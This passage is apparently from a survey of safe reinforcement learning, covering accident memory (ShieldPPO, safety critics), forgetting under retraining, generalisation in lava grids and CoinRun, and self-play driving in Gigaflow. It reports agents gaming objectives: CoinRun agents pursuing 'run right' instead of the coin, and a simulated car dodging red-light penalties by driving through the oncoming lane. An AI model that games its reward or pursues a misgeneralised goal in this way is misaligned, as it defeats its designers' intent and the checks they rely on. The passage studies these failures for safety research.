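They also tried drawing accidents from the replay memory more often with a plain DQN. This did not help, which suggests that the rarity of accidents in the memory is not the only problem. They concluded that the agent needs a danger zone around the accident, not just more replays of the accident itself. That is plausible, since replaying the accident mainly corrects the estimate for the last move, but other sources of instability in the DQN could also explain the result.

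### Storing mistakes in a table

Another approach is to keep the record of accidents outside the network. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) did this in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* with ShieldPPO. It is a variant of PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy in small steps. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, ShieldPPO stores the state and the action in a table. From then on, it sets the probability of that action in that state to zero, so the agent can't repeat the accident even if the network forgets it.

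ShieldPPO was tested in LavaGrid, where an agent has to cross a grid to a goal. About 94% of episodes have no lava. In the rest, lava covers some of the tiles, in one of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ arrangements. The agent cannot see the lava and receives only a code for the arrangement, so it has no way to generalise from one arrangement to another. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava.

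Only ShieldPPO reliably reached the best policy. Every other method repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO and a risk-averse algorithm mostly learned not to move, which is why the risk-averse algorithm made the fewest mistakes. ShieldPPO may have earned more reward because it was penalized only once for each common mistake, so the penalties never led it to stop moving.

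The table also helps with other tasks and can be shared between agents. When the goal could be in any of three corners, ShieldPPO learned the best policy after about 30,000 steps on average, while all the other methods learned to stand still. Ten agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes in total.

These results depend on three assumptions. The states must be discrete so that the same one can occur twice, the table must fit in memory, and something must tell the agent which action was the mistake. The mistake can be hard to identify when it came many steps before the crash. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that investigators could identify it, as they already do after aviation accidents.

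The first assumption fails in most physical tasks. In their follow-up on simulated driving, Shperberg and colleagues found that the table gave no advantage over ordinary PPO, because the car almost never returned to exactly the same state. They replaced the table with rules. After each new kind of crash, they paused training while one of them, acting as the expert, wrote a rule against all crashes of that kind. One such rule banned the car from accelerating when it could no longer stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked.

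With this method, a human expert does the generalising by writing rules that cover the agent's crashes. Twenty-eight rules covered every crash in all five runs, and most of them came in the first 40,000 steps. The mistake rate quickly fell to almost zero. One crash showed why the expert could not have written all the rules in advance. Two other vehicles collided at an intersection and one slid into the agent's path, a case that an existing industry safety model did not cover.

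### Overestimating the chance of failure

A network can also do the generalising if it is trained to overestimate danger. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a "safety critic" to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure. Its training pushes the estimate up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions already in the replay memory. Actions the agent has not tried therefore tend to look more dangerous than they are, whereas the optimistic methods for slot machines make untried actions look better than they are likely to be.

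Before each step, the agent proposes an action and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it proposes another, up to 100 times, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the failure rate the designer allows and the recent failure rate. Suppose the designer allows 3% of episodes to fail and $\gamma = 0.99$. If 1% failed recently, the threshold is 0.0002. If more than 3% failed, the threshold is negative, so no action passes and the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

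On simulated tasks with a moving point, a car, a robot arm and a four-legged robot, this method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. It needs only a signal that a failure has occurred, not a map of the dangers. But even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the allowed failure rate to zero, the agents failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The average failure rate dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes. The four-legged robot also had the advantage of starting with a controller that could already keep it standing.

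### The accident has to come first

All these methods learn from harm that has already happened. Lipton and colleagues assume that the agent can recognise each catastrophe as it occurs, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that an agent with only a failure signal must fail a few times. In a chemical plant, the first example in the danger buffer would be an explosion. Harm that nobody notices never enters the buffer, and the steps leading up to it may count as safe.

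An agent can still get this experience from other sources. ShieldPPO can start with another agent's table, a rule-based shield can start with an expert's rules, and a safety critic can start with recorded data.

Recent work still uses remembered accidents, although often to speed up learning. The method in *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) stores the last steps before a robot falls or collides. At each step, it compares five or ten possible actions with stored failures from similar states and favours the actions least like those failures. In one simulated humanoid task, this raised the average episode length early in training from 431 to 829 steps, out of a maximum of 1,000. That lowers the maximum number of falls over 100,000 steps from about 230 to about 120. The agent still has to fall sometimes to build up its memory.

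### Forgetting when the task changes

The DQN forgot even though its environment stayed the same. Robots wear out, suffer damage and receive new tasks, and researchers have recently studied whether they still behave safely after the retraining that follows.

In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) trained simulated running robots to stay below a speed limit while their legs broke off and were later restored. Robots trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm designed for safety, mostly kept to the limit but forgot how to run well with their legs intact. Robots trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method designed to prevent forgetting, remembered more but did not keep to the limit. EWC estimates how much each network weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones,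 so it preserves whatever the network learned before, including any unsafe behaviour.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, added a robot arm that must close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed, but CPO's violations jumped when the task switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task came up a second time.

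A version of EWC that subtracts safety violations from the reward avoided those jumps, but it completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that rarely completes its task may have fewer chances to hit the mug, so the lack of violations is weak evidence that it remembered the rule. Coursey and colleagues conclude that no existing method solves both problems. Their test was fairly lenient, since they told the agents when the task changed and limited only the average amount of harm.

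*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) measured the forgetting more directly. Agents learned to cross a frozen lake, a small grid with holes in it. They were then retrained with the holes moved and tested on the original lake. Their input included a label telling them which lake they were on. After ordinary retraining, they still chose a safe move in 88% of the cells next to a hole, but only one agent in ten avoided falling in, and it never reached the goal. Forgetting the safe move in just a few cells can make an agent fall in if those cells are on its path. With EWC, six in ten stayed out of the holes.

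With the SafeAdapt method, all ten did, and nine reached the goal. Before retraining, the method calculates a range for each network weight. As long as every weight stays within its range, the agent's preferred action is provably safe in every dangerous cell of the old lake. After each update, the method moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

This guarantee requires a finite set of states and a list of every unsafe move, so the designer must already know all the old dangers. It covers the agent's preferred action but not random exploratory moves, and it doesn't protect the agent from the holes in the new lake.

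Some of this work has been tested on real robots. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a robot arm in a simulator with widely varied conditions, so that it encountered unsafe states there first. They then let the policy adapt on the real arm, using EWC to protect what it had learned and a safety limit ten times stricter than in simulation. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning, reports that the arm adapted with less forgetting and kept its average safety costs under control in the conditions tested.

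The survey also warns that old safety labels need checking when a robot's dynamics or sensors change. If someone moves the lava but the agent receives the same code as before, even a previously accurate ShieldPPO table will block harmless moves and allow fatal ones.

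## Lava grids and CoinRun: safe in training, unsafe in new levels

An agent can fall into lava as often as it needs to while training in a simulator, but when it is later tested in a place it has never seen, even the first fall counts. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied this situation with small grids and a video game in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*.

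The agents trained on a limited number of levels, where accidents did not matter, and then got one attempt at each unseen level, with no further learning. The unseen levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, so the agents faced familiar kinds of danger in new positions. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the work, gives the example of a hot oven, which people know not to touch even in an unfamiliar room.

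### Lava in a new place

DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* includes an earlier test, set in a lava world. During training, the shortest route to the goal runs beside a lava lake. For the test, the lake moves into the next row and blocks that route, so an agent that has only memorised the route will walk into the lava. Training on a single layout gives an agent little reason to learn anything else, so Kenton and colleagues varied the number of training layouts.

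The lava grids measured five cells by five, with one lava cell and one goal. In one version the agent saw the whole grid, and in the other it uncovered the map as it moved. There are 600 ways to place the lava and the goal, before counting different walls or starting points for the agent.

They compared six methods. The baseline was an ordinary DQN, the kind of agent that kept falling off the hill in Adventure Seeker. The others included an ensemble of nine DQNs and a DQN with a "blocker", a classifier that can veto its moves.

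The ordinary DQN could walk into lava on unseen grids even when it had a perfect record on the training grids. Even after near-optimal play on 1,000 training grids, it did not reliably avoid catastrophes on new ones. Training had adjusted the network's weights until it did well on those particular grids, so its record on them is weak evidence of how it will do on others. Completing 1,000 unseen grids without an accident would be much better evidence, since it would put the accident rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

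The ensemble and the blocker reduced the number of catastrophes, even when the agent had seen only a few training grids, but did not eliminate them. According to OATML, neither lowered the share of grids that the agents solved. This matters because an agent can always avoid lava by standing still, as several did in LavaGrid.

### How the ensemble and the blocker change a move

Suppose the agent has lava on its left and open floor above it. The ensemble chooses a move as follows:

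1. Each of the nine networks estimates the return for every move. Eight of them rate "left" at −0.6, but the ninth has picked up a false pattern from the training grids and rates it at +0.9. All nine rate "up" at 0.5.
2. The program averages the nine estimates for each move, which gives −0.43 for "left" and 0.5 for "up".
3. The agent takes the move with the highest average, so it goes up. The ninth network on its own would have gone left, into the lava.

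OATML shows a real case like this, in which one of the nine networks preferred the fatal move and the average overruled it.

Averaging helps only with mistakes that the networks do not share. If seven of the nine networks had rated "left" at +0.9, the average would have been 0.57, and the agent would have walked into the lava. Networks that learn from the same few grids can easily have the same gap in their experience.

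The blocker is a classifier that estimates only the probability that a proposed action will be catastrophic. If the estimate is above 50%, the program blocks the action and the agent has to take another. The classifier does not have to locate the goal or judge how good any route is, which may make its task easier to learn from a few grids. Lipton and colleagues' danger model made a similar prediction, but they used it to lower the agent's reward during training. The blocker checks each action before the agent takes it, so it can stop a bad move that the DQN still rates highest.

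A 50% threshold is high when the outcome is a catastrophe, because it allows an action that the classifier rates as 45% likely to be fatal. A lower threshold would block more fatal moves but also more harmless ones, and an agent with too few moves left may never reach the goal.

### A jump that goes wrong five steps later

Kenton and colleagues then tested agents in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a small figure runs and jumps past obstacles, monsters and lava to reach a coin. They trained ensembles of five agents with PPO on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Here, averaging over the ensemble did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

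They suggest that timing explains the difference. In the grid, a fatal move kills at once, so the agent only has to recognise lava in the next cell. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land in the lava, and the agent cannot change course in the air. It makes the mistake on solid ground, in a state that may look safe, and nothing it does afterwards matters. To generalise, the agent has to recognise a bad take-off in a new level from its speed, the width of the gap and what lies on the other side.

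OATML also suspects that combining agents can make successive actions incoherent. For example, some of the five agents might take a running jump over a pit, while the others would stop at the edge until a monster has passed. Either plan is safe if the agent carries it through, but a combination of the two may hesitate during the run-up, jump too slowly and land in the pit. A grid has no momentum, so changing plans halfway wastes at most a few steps. Both explanations fit the result, but no separate experiment tested either one.

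The ensemble was more useful as an alarm. The researchers ran it once through each of 1,000 unseen levels and tried to predict, at each step, whether a catastrophe was coming. They combined the mean of the five agents' value estimates, which should drop when a catastrophe is likely, with the standard deviation, which grows when the estimates differ. If the combined score crossed a threshold, a person could take over.

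Adding the standard deviation to the mean clearly improved predictions when agents had trained on 10 levels and the prediction window was one step. It helped less with a ten-step window or after training on 200 levels. Catastrophes were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

Danger is easier to predict just before it happens, but a prediction that late is less useful. If a fatal jump takes five steps to land, a warning one step before the agent hits the lava comes too late, because the agent is already falling. A warning ten steps ahead could still prevent the jump, but the ensemble's disagreement helped less with predictions that far ahead. False alarms are also a problem. A detector that wrongly fires on 1% of safe steps would interrupt a safe 100-step level about once.

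### Why a visible danger can still be hidden

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that such failures come partly from what standard training optimizes for, so a better network might not be enough to prevent them.

Suppose a robot faces two doors. One leads to the exit and the other to lava, which carries a 100-point penalty. A handwritten sign always shows which door is safe, so the robot can see everything it needs. It can also look through a window first, for a one-point penalty. In training, it meets 50 signs and learns to read all of them. Looking through the window then only loses it a point, so training removes the habit.

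In a new building with new handwriting, the robot reads the sign correctly 90% of the time. Walking through the door it has read as safe loses 10 points on average, while looking first would lose one. The robot still doesn't look, because looking was the worse choice in every building where it trained.

Even with the sign in plain view, a robot that cannot be sure of reading it correctly is in much the same position as one that cannot see it. In Ghosh and colleagues' own example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows. Peeking works 95% of the time in any zoo, but training favours the map because it identifies the right enclosure every time in the training zoos. If the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

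They make the argument precise with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of a task in which the agent sees only part of the state. Let $D$ be the agent's training experience, and let $P(M \mid D)$ be the probability of each possible environment $M$ in the light of it. From the agent's side, a test episode is as if someone had drawn an environment from this distribution without telling the agent which. The expected test return of a policy $\pi$ is then

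$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[\,J_M(\pi)\,]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its return in environment $M$. They call this an epistemic POMDP, because only the agent's lack of experience hides the environment from it.

The policy that maximises this average usually needs a memory, because early events in the episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. It may also take actions that are not the best choice in any of the possible environments, such as looking through the window. Learning the best policy for the training levels gives an agent no incentive to use memory or take such actions.

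Ghosh and colleagues turned clothing pictures into a guessing game. The agent sees one picture and guesses what it shows until it is right, losing a point for every wrong guess. When a DQN guessed wrong on a new picture, it kept repeating that guess. Versions of the agent that switched to random guesses or worked by elimination after a first error did as well as the DQN in training and better on new pictures.

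Suppose, for example, that the agent is 60% sure a picture shows a coat, 30% sure it shows a shirt and 10% sure it shows a dress, and that the episode stops after 20 guesses. If it always guesses "coat", it makes 8 wrong guesses on average. If it rules out each failed guess, it averages 0.5. Without a memory, it can still get down to about 1.7 by guessing at random with suitable probabilities.

A recent result on Procgen is consistent with this. PPO gives each action a probability, and at test time the agent can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely action. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tried both with the same trained networks, after a fairly short training run on 200 levels. On unseen CoinRun levels, sampling from the probabilities scored 5.72, which means the agent got the coin in about 57% of episodes. Always taking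 the most likely action scored 3.57, close to the 3.28 scored by choosing actions uniformly at random. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most likely action may repeat a failing path forever, but did not isolate that cause. In another game, FruitBot, always taking the most likely action worked better than sampling.

Learning by elimination works well for identifying a coat, but it is dangerous when a wrong guess can be fatal, as in crossing a minefield. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the epistemic POMDP, notes that an agent adapting during the test has to explore, which can reduce its reward. The best policy weighs that loss against the value of what the agent learns. If the penalty for lava is large enough, the agent will look before it walks, provided that the environment offers a harmless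 way to look and the agent has learned to use it.

Sometimes an agent has to test its guesses because no fixed behaviour could work. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) considers a control that works normally in one environment and in reverse in another. A policy that makes progress in the first does the opposite in the second, so an agent that cannot tell them apart can only hedge. To tell them apart, the agent can try a small action, just as a driver in an unfamiliar car could tap the pedal gently to see what happens.

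Ghosh and colleagues also built a practical method, LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. With 200 training levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO on unseen levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network, while LEEP avoided the decline.

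This way of combining policies is optimistic, whereas a safety designer would want caution at the edge of a pit. Suppose the agent can only jump or wait, and jumping is fatal. If three policies give the jump a probability of 5% and the fourth gives it 90%, the combined policy jumps 49% of the time, while a plain average would jump 26% of the time. LEEP's penalty discourages such disagreement between policies. The optimistic rule scored better than the average in the researchers' tests, but those tests measured return and did not count catastrophes separately.

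### Running right past the coin

An agent can also handle the dangers of a new level well and still do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents in CoinRun, where the coin is the only source of reward and normally stands at the far right of the level, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents jumped over the obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

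Langosco and colleagues distinguish capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it reaches the end of the level without the coin. In the second case, the agent keeps its capabilities but behaves as if something other than the coin earned the reward. They consider this more dangerous than the accidents an incompetent agent causes, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

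In training, "get the coin" and "run right" earned the agents exactly the same reward, so their experience gave them no evidence that the coin was the intended goal. Running right is probably also easier to learn, since it does not require the network to recognise a coin.

The researchers made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was simply running right or heading for the wall, where the coin had always been during training. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. But the part of the network that estimates values gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to them. The agent's behaviour and its value estimates had therefore gone wrong in different ways, so a monitor based on the value estimates could wrongly predict where the agent is heading.

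Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell the failures apart. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a fixed rule. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of over 99% that the agent was pursuing a goal when its path led to the wrong place, and about 7% when its path had broken down. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

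Success rates alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to fetch it wherever it was. In both cases, however, the designers knew which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. An agent that has seen only orange lava might likewise have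 learned to avoid orange things rather than lava, and it would still look safe in every test with orange lava.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why an agent may still learn the wrong goal when a few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal fails in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues it loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may leave the agent with that goal. The same applies to a danger that appears in 1% of training levels, unless its penalty is far larger than the ordinary rewards.

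In two of their three grid-maze tasks, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels exposed it. In the third, about 1% was enough. Exposing the wrong goal in 2% of levels is therefore not enough for every task.

One proposal is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. An agent that ignores cheese that has been moved has high regret in that level, so the program keeps giving it similar levels until its behavior changes. In theory, if an agent's highest regret is small enough, it cannot pursue the wrong goal in any level available for training.

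In practice, the program has to estimate the best possible return. In one maze task, where the wrong goal was to run to the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded even when only 1% of levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In a task with keys and chests, one of them did worse than choosing levels at random. It used the agent's best score so far as its estimate, and the agent had rarely done well in the distinguishing levels. The method also needs a way to find or create such levels, and a reward that is correct in them.

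### What has improved since 2019

Agents now train on far more levels. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on up to 50,000 computer-generated levels of Super Mario Bros. and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The "runner" earned rewards only for making progress and finishing the level. The "killer" also earned rewards for defeating enemies, and the "collector" for gathering coins and power-ups.

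| Training levels | Runner: unseen levels won | Killer: unseen levels won | Collector: unseen levels won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

All three improved greatly from 100 to 10,000 levels, but the last increase hardly helped the runner and made the killer worse. Total training time stayed the same, so each level came up less often, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer needed more practice on each one.

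These figures are not safety rates, because a level counts as won if any of ten attempts succeeds, even if the agent dies in the first nine. Kenton and colleagues' agents had only one attempt. If the ten attempts are independent, the collector's 85.5% win rate is compatible with a first-attempt success rate anywhere from about 18% to 85.5%, depending on how much the levels differ in difficulty.

Training on more levels also makes a rare danger more likely to appear. If the danger occurs in 1% of levels, a random set of 10 has a 90% chance of not including it, a set of 200 has a 13% chance, and a set of 1,000 almost certainly includes it. If it occurs in 0.1% of levels, even a set of 200 has an 82% chance of not including it.

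Agents still struggle in levels they have not seen. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO trained for 30 million steps on a single level and did well there, but it remained poor on unseen levels. When real levels are scarce, a learned model can generate more. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trained agents in levels that such a model generated from recorded play. On held-out Procgen levels, these agents beat earlier methods for learning from recordings. The generated levels can help only with dangers that the model reproduces, and the model has little basis for generating lava if the recordings contain none.

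Other recent work follows Ghosh and colleagues in building agents that adapt during the test. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) keeps the network's weights fixed but includes in its input everything that has happened so far in the new environment. One task is a 9-by-9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles. The agent sees only its own position, so it has to find the obstacles by stepping on them. The obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in the test.

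Over successive episodes in a new grid, the agent's rewards rose and its collisions fell. It also took more risks when the user set a larger collision budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. The 2019 agents, by contrast, could not learn anything from a test level. But the method is suited to collisions the agent can survive. The budgets in the hidden grid ranged from 1 to 10 collisions per episode, and an agent whose first collision is fatal has no later episode in which to improve.

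*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested how well a fixed network can adapt to a new environment by observing it. The model predicts what will happen next in a small grid world. It was trained on the world's mechanisms one at a time, then tested on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy was 31.6% with no examples from the new world and 69.3% with 256 observed steps. When the researchers added an unfamiliar rule, a gate that blocks sideways movement, examples improved the model's overall accuracy but lowered it in cases where the gate should have stopped the agent. The model often predicted that the agent would pass straight through. The higher overall accuracy is therefore a poor reason to trust the model to plan a route near a cliff.

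An agent could also detect when it is unsure and rely on something else. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) estimates a policy's epistemic uncertainty by running its network several times with random parts switched off, and uses a small language model to plan when the uncertainty is high. As in CoinRun, the agent has to detect its uncertainty before it takes an irreversible action.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee. It proves that, with high probability, every policy its agent uses while learning the real task is safe. The agent may break the safety rules in simulation, where it samples many tasks and learns a good policy for each clearly different one, along with a single cautious policy that is safe in all of them. In the real task, it starts from the cautious policy and mixes in the others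 as it finds out which suit the task. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method in a grid world.

A policy counts as safe here if its discounted safety score is acceptable on average. A mixture picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it, so it can count as safe even if it sometimes picks an unsafe policy, as long as the cautious policy brings the average score up to an acceptable level. This definition suits gradual damage, such as wear and tear, better than a single fatal mistake, such as stepping into lava.

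The proof also assumes that some policy is safe, with a margin, in every task the agent could meet. A car that can always stop in time may satisfy this assumption. The robot with two doors does not if it must choose one without looking, because a policy that ignores the sign will be wrong in some buildings, and the robot cannot reliably read the signs in new buildings. If the robot can look through the window or stay where it is, a cautious policy exists.

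## Driving learned in simulation, where crashes do no harm

An agent can learn to drive in a simulator by crashing, without hurting anyone. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy this way on a far larger scale than earlier experiments. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and never saw a recording of a person driving. The researchers then tested it in other simulators, where the traffic behaved differently.

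### A city full of learners

The Gigaflow simulator represents vehicles as rectangles and lanes as strips of four-sided tiles one metre long. Each driver receives numbers rather than camera images. These describe its own vehicle, the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the size, position and velocity of other vehicles, but not where the other drivers are going.

Because this world is simple, eight graphics processors can run 38,400 copies of it at once, with up to 150 road users in each. They simulate 42 years of driving per hour. Training covered about 9,500 years of driving in under ten days and cost under $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

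That is enough driving to encounter very rare events many times. Suppose a type of event happens once every 10 million kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year for 50 years has about a 7% chance of encountering it. The policy would encounter it about 160 times, if the simulator produced it at the same rate.

A single neural network controls every car, truck, bicycle and pedestrian. Researchers call this self-play, because the agent learns among copies of itself, as some Go programs do. The main rewards are:

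| Event | Points | Range of the weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | none |
| Collision at speed $v$, in metres per second | $-(\alpha + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 1 |
| Each limit on comfort exceeded, per step | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 0.1 |

Smaller reward terms encourage drivers to keep to their lane, make progress and avoid reversing. At the start of each episode, the program draws new reward weights for every driver. A driver with a collision weight of 0 loses 0.5 points for a crash at 5 metres per second, half of what it earns for reaching a waypoint. With a weight of 3, it loses 3.5 points. The network receives each driver's weights as input, so it learns both reckless and careful styles, and the designers can select a careful one after training.

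Training with longer, more realistic red lights could have taught the agent to run them, because it discounts later rewards. Each 0.3-second step of delay multiplies a reward's present value by 0.999. Suppose a driver at a red light expects 10 more points once it gets moving. Waiting ten seconds lowers the present value of those points by about 0.3, less than the maximum penalty of 1 for running the light. Waiting a minute lowers it by 1.8, so the driver would do better to run the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. The trained policy still waited at longer lights in the tests, which they attribute to its reacting only to the current scene.

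### Where the dangerous encounters come from

When a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other cars keep to their paths even if the agent swerves in front of them. In self-play, the other cars react to the agent and improve along with it. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a later driving simulator, describes this improvement as an automatic curriculum of increasingly hard interactions.

In one Gigaflow test, an accident narrowed several lanes to one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through. After 100 billion, every car merged without incident.

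But copies that all drive well give each other little practice with danger. In Adventure Seeker, the DQN forgot about the drop once falls became rare, and drivers that hardly ever crash could have the same problem. Gigaflow keeps creating dangerous situations by varying the drivers. They cannot see each other's reward weights, so they cannot predict whether an approaching car will stop at a red light. Up to 5% of them occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. The program leaves these drivers' experience out of training, so the network learns to cope with their behavior without copying it.

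The program also varies the size of road users, from pedestrians to vehicles seven metres long, and how strongly they respond to the throttle and steering. It stretches, skews and mirrors eight maps to make 128. Traffic lights have random timings, and in a fifth of episodes none of them work.

Most driving is uneventful. The program therefore discards the steps that turned out much as a second network had predicted, which are about 80% of the total, and trains on the rest. In shorter training runs, a policy trained without this filter did clearly worse on one driving benchmark and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

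### Unfamiliar traffic in other simulators

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three standard benchmarks without further training. Each earlier system in the table had been built for a single benchmark.

| Benchmark | Test | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes from recorded city traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
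| Waymax | Eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings | 99.2 | 94.3 |

These scores are good evidence of generalisation, but only nuPlan and Waymax tested the policy on unfamiliar road networks, because its training maps were distorted versions of CARLA's own. In the recorded scenes, people determined only where the other cars started and, in Waymax, the paths they followed. A formula set the cars' speed according to the gap ahead. The policy therefore had to handle a new kind of simulated driver, not people who could respond to it, although the paper describes these scenes as driving among human drivers.

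In a separate test among copies of itself, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. The researchers compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. Their count is stricter in that it includes every collision and every departure from the road. But the test was easier than training. All the drivers were set to put safety first, traffic lights kept regular timings, the vehicles moved without random noise, and each driver allowed an extra 10 centimetres of clearance.

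### Who caused the remaining crashes

The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions the policy had in 44,097 Waymax scenes. They blamed 55.6% on the other simulated cars, which might, for example, swerve straight into the policy's car. In another 41.7%, the scene began with a collision already under way, usually with a pedestrian. They judged only five collisions to be both the policy's fault and avoidable.

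In nuPlan, they attributed none of the 15 collisions to the policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor errors, four from pedestrians who did not react to the car, and two from other drivers running red lights. In CARLA, a third of all recorded infractions came from gridlock caused by the benchmark's own traffic, and a fifth came from pedestrians or cyclists darting into the road.

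This explanation is plausible, since the original human drives register a collision in 0.61% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for the policy. But the policy was meant to drive defensively, without relying on others to cooperate, so a crash that another driver caused can still be a failure.

The five avoidable crashes occurred in about 98 hours of Waymax scenes, or about one every 20 hours, compared with one incident every 17.5 years among careful copies. The scenes include merges, unprotected turns and encounters with cyclists, so 20 hours is not an estimate for everyday driving. Still, the large difference shows how much a safety record depends on the surrounding traffic.

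Neither the amount of experience nor self-play fully explains the benchmark scores. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on the same nuPlan test after a thousandth as many steps, though it used a similar amount of computation because its simulator was slower. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic.

Reproducing the result has also proved hard. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed much of the Gigaflow recipe on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their better model collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, about five times Gigaflow's rate. It had only 57 years of simulated experience and a network about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the higher rate.

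Some of its failures came from the simulator's rules. The simulator penalised a car for running a red light only if the car crossed a line painted across its own lane. In about 16% of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. More training would not necessarily correct this, because the manoeuvre avoids the penalty.

### When the simulated road has the wrong grip

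The mismatch that Sutton and Barto warned about can come from the simulator's physics. A policy may learn exactly how hard a simulated car can brake, then drive a real car on a wetter road, where it can't brake as hard. Domain randomisation addresses this by varying the simulator's settings during training, ideally over a range that includes the real conditions.

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Its shortest stopping distance is

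$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

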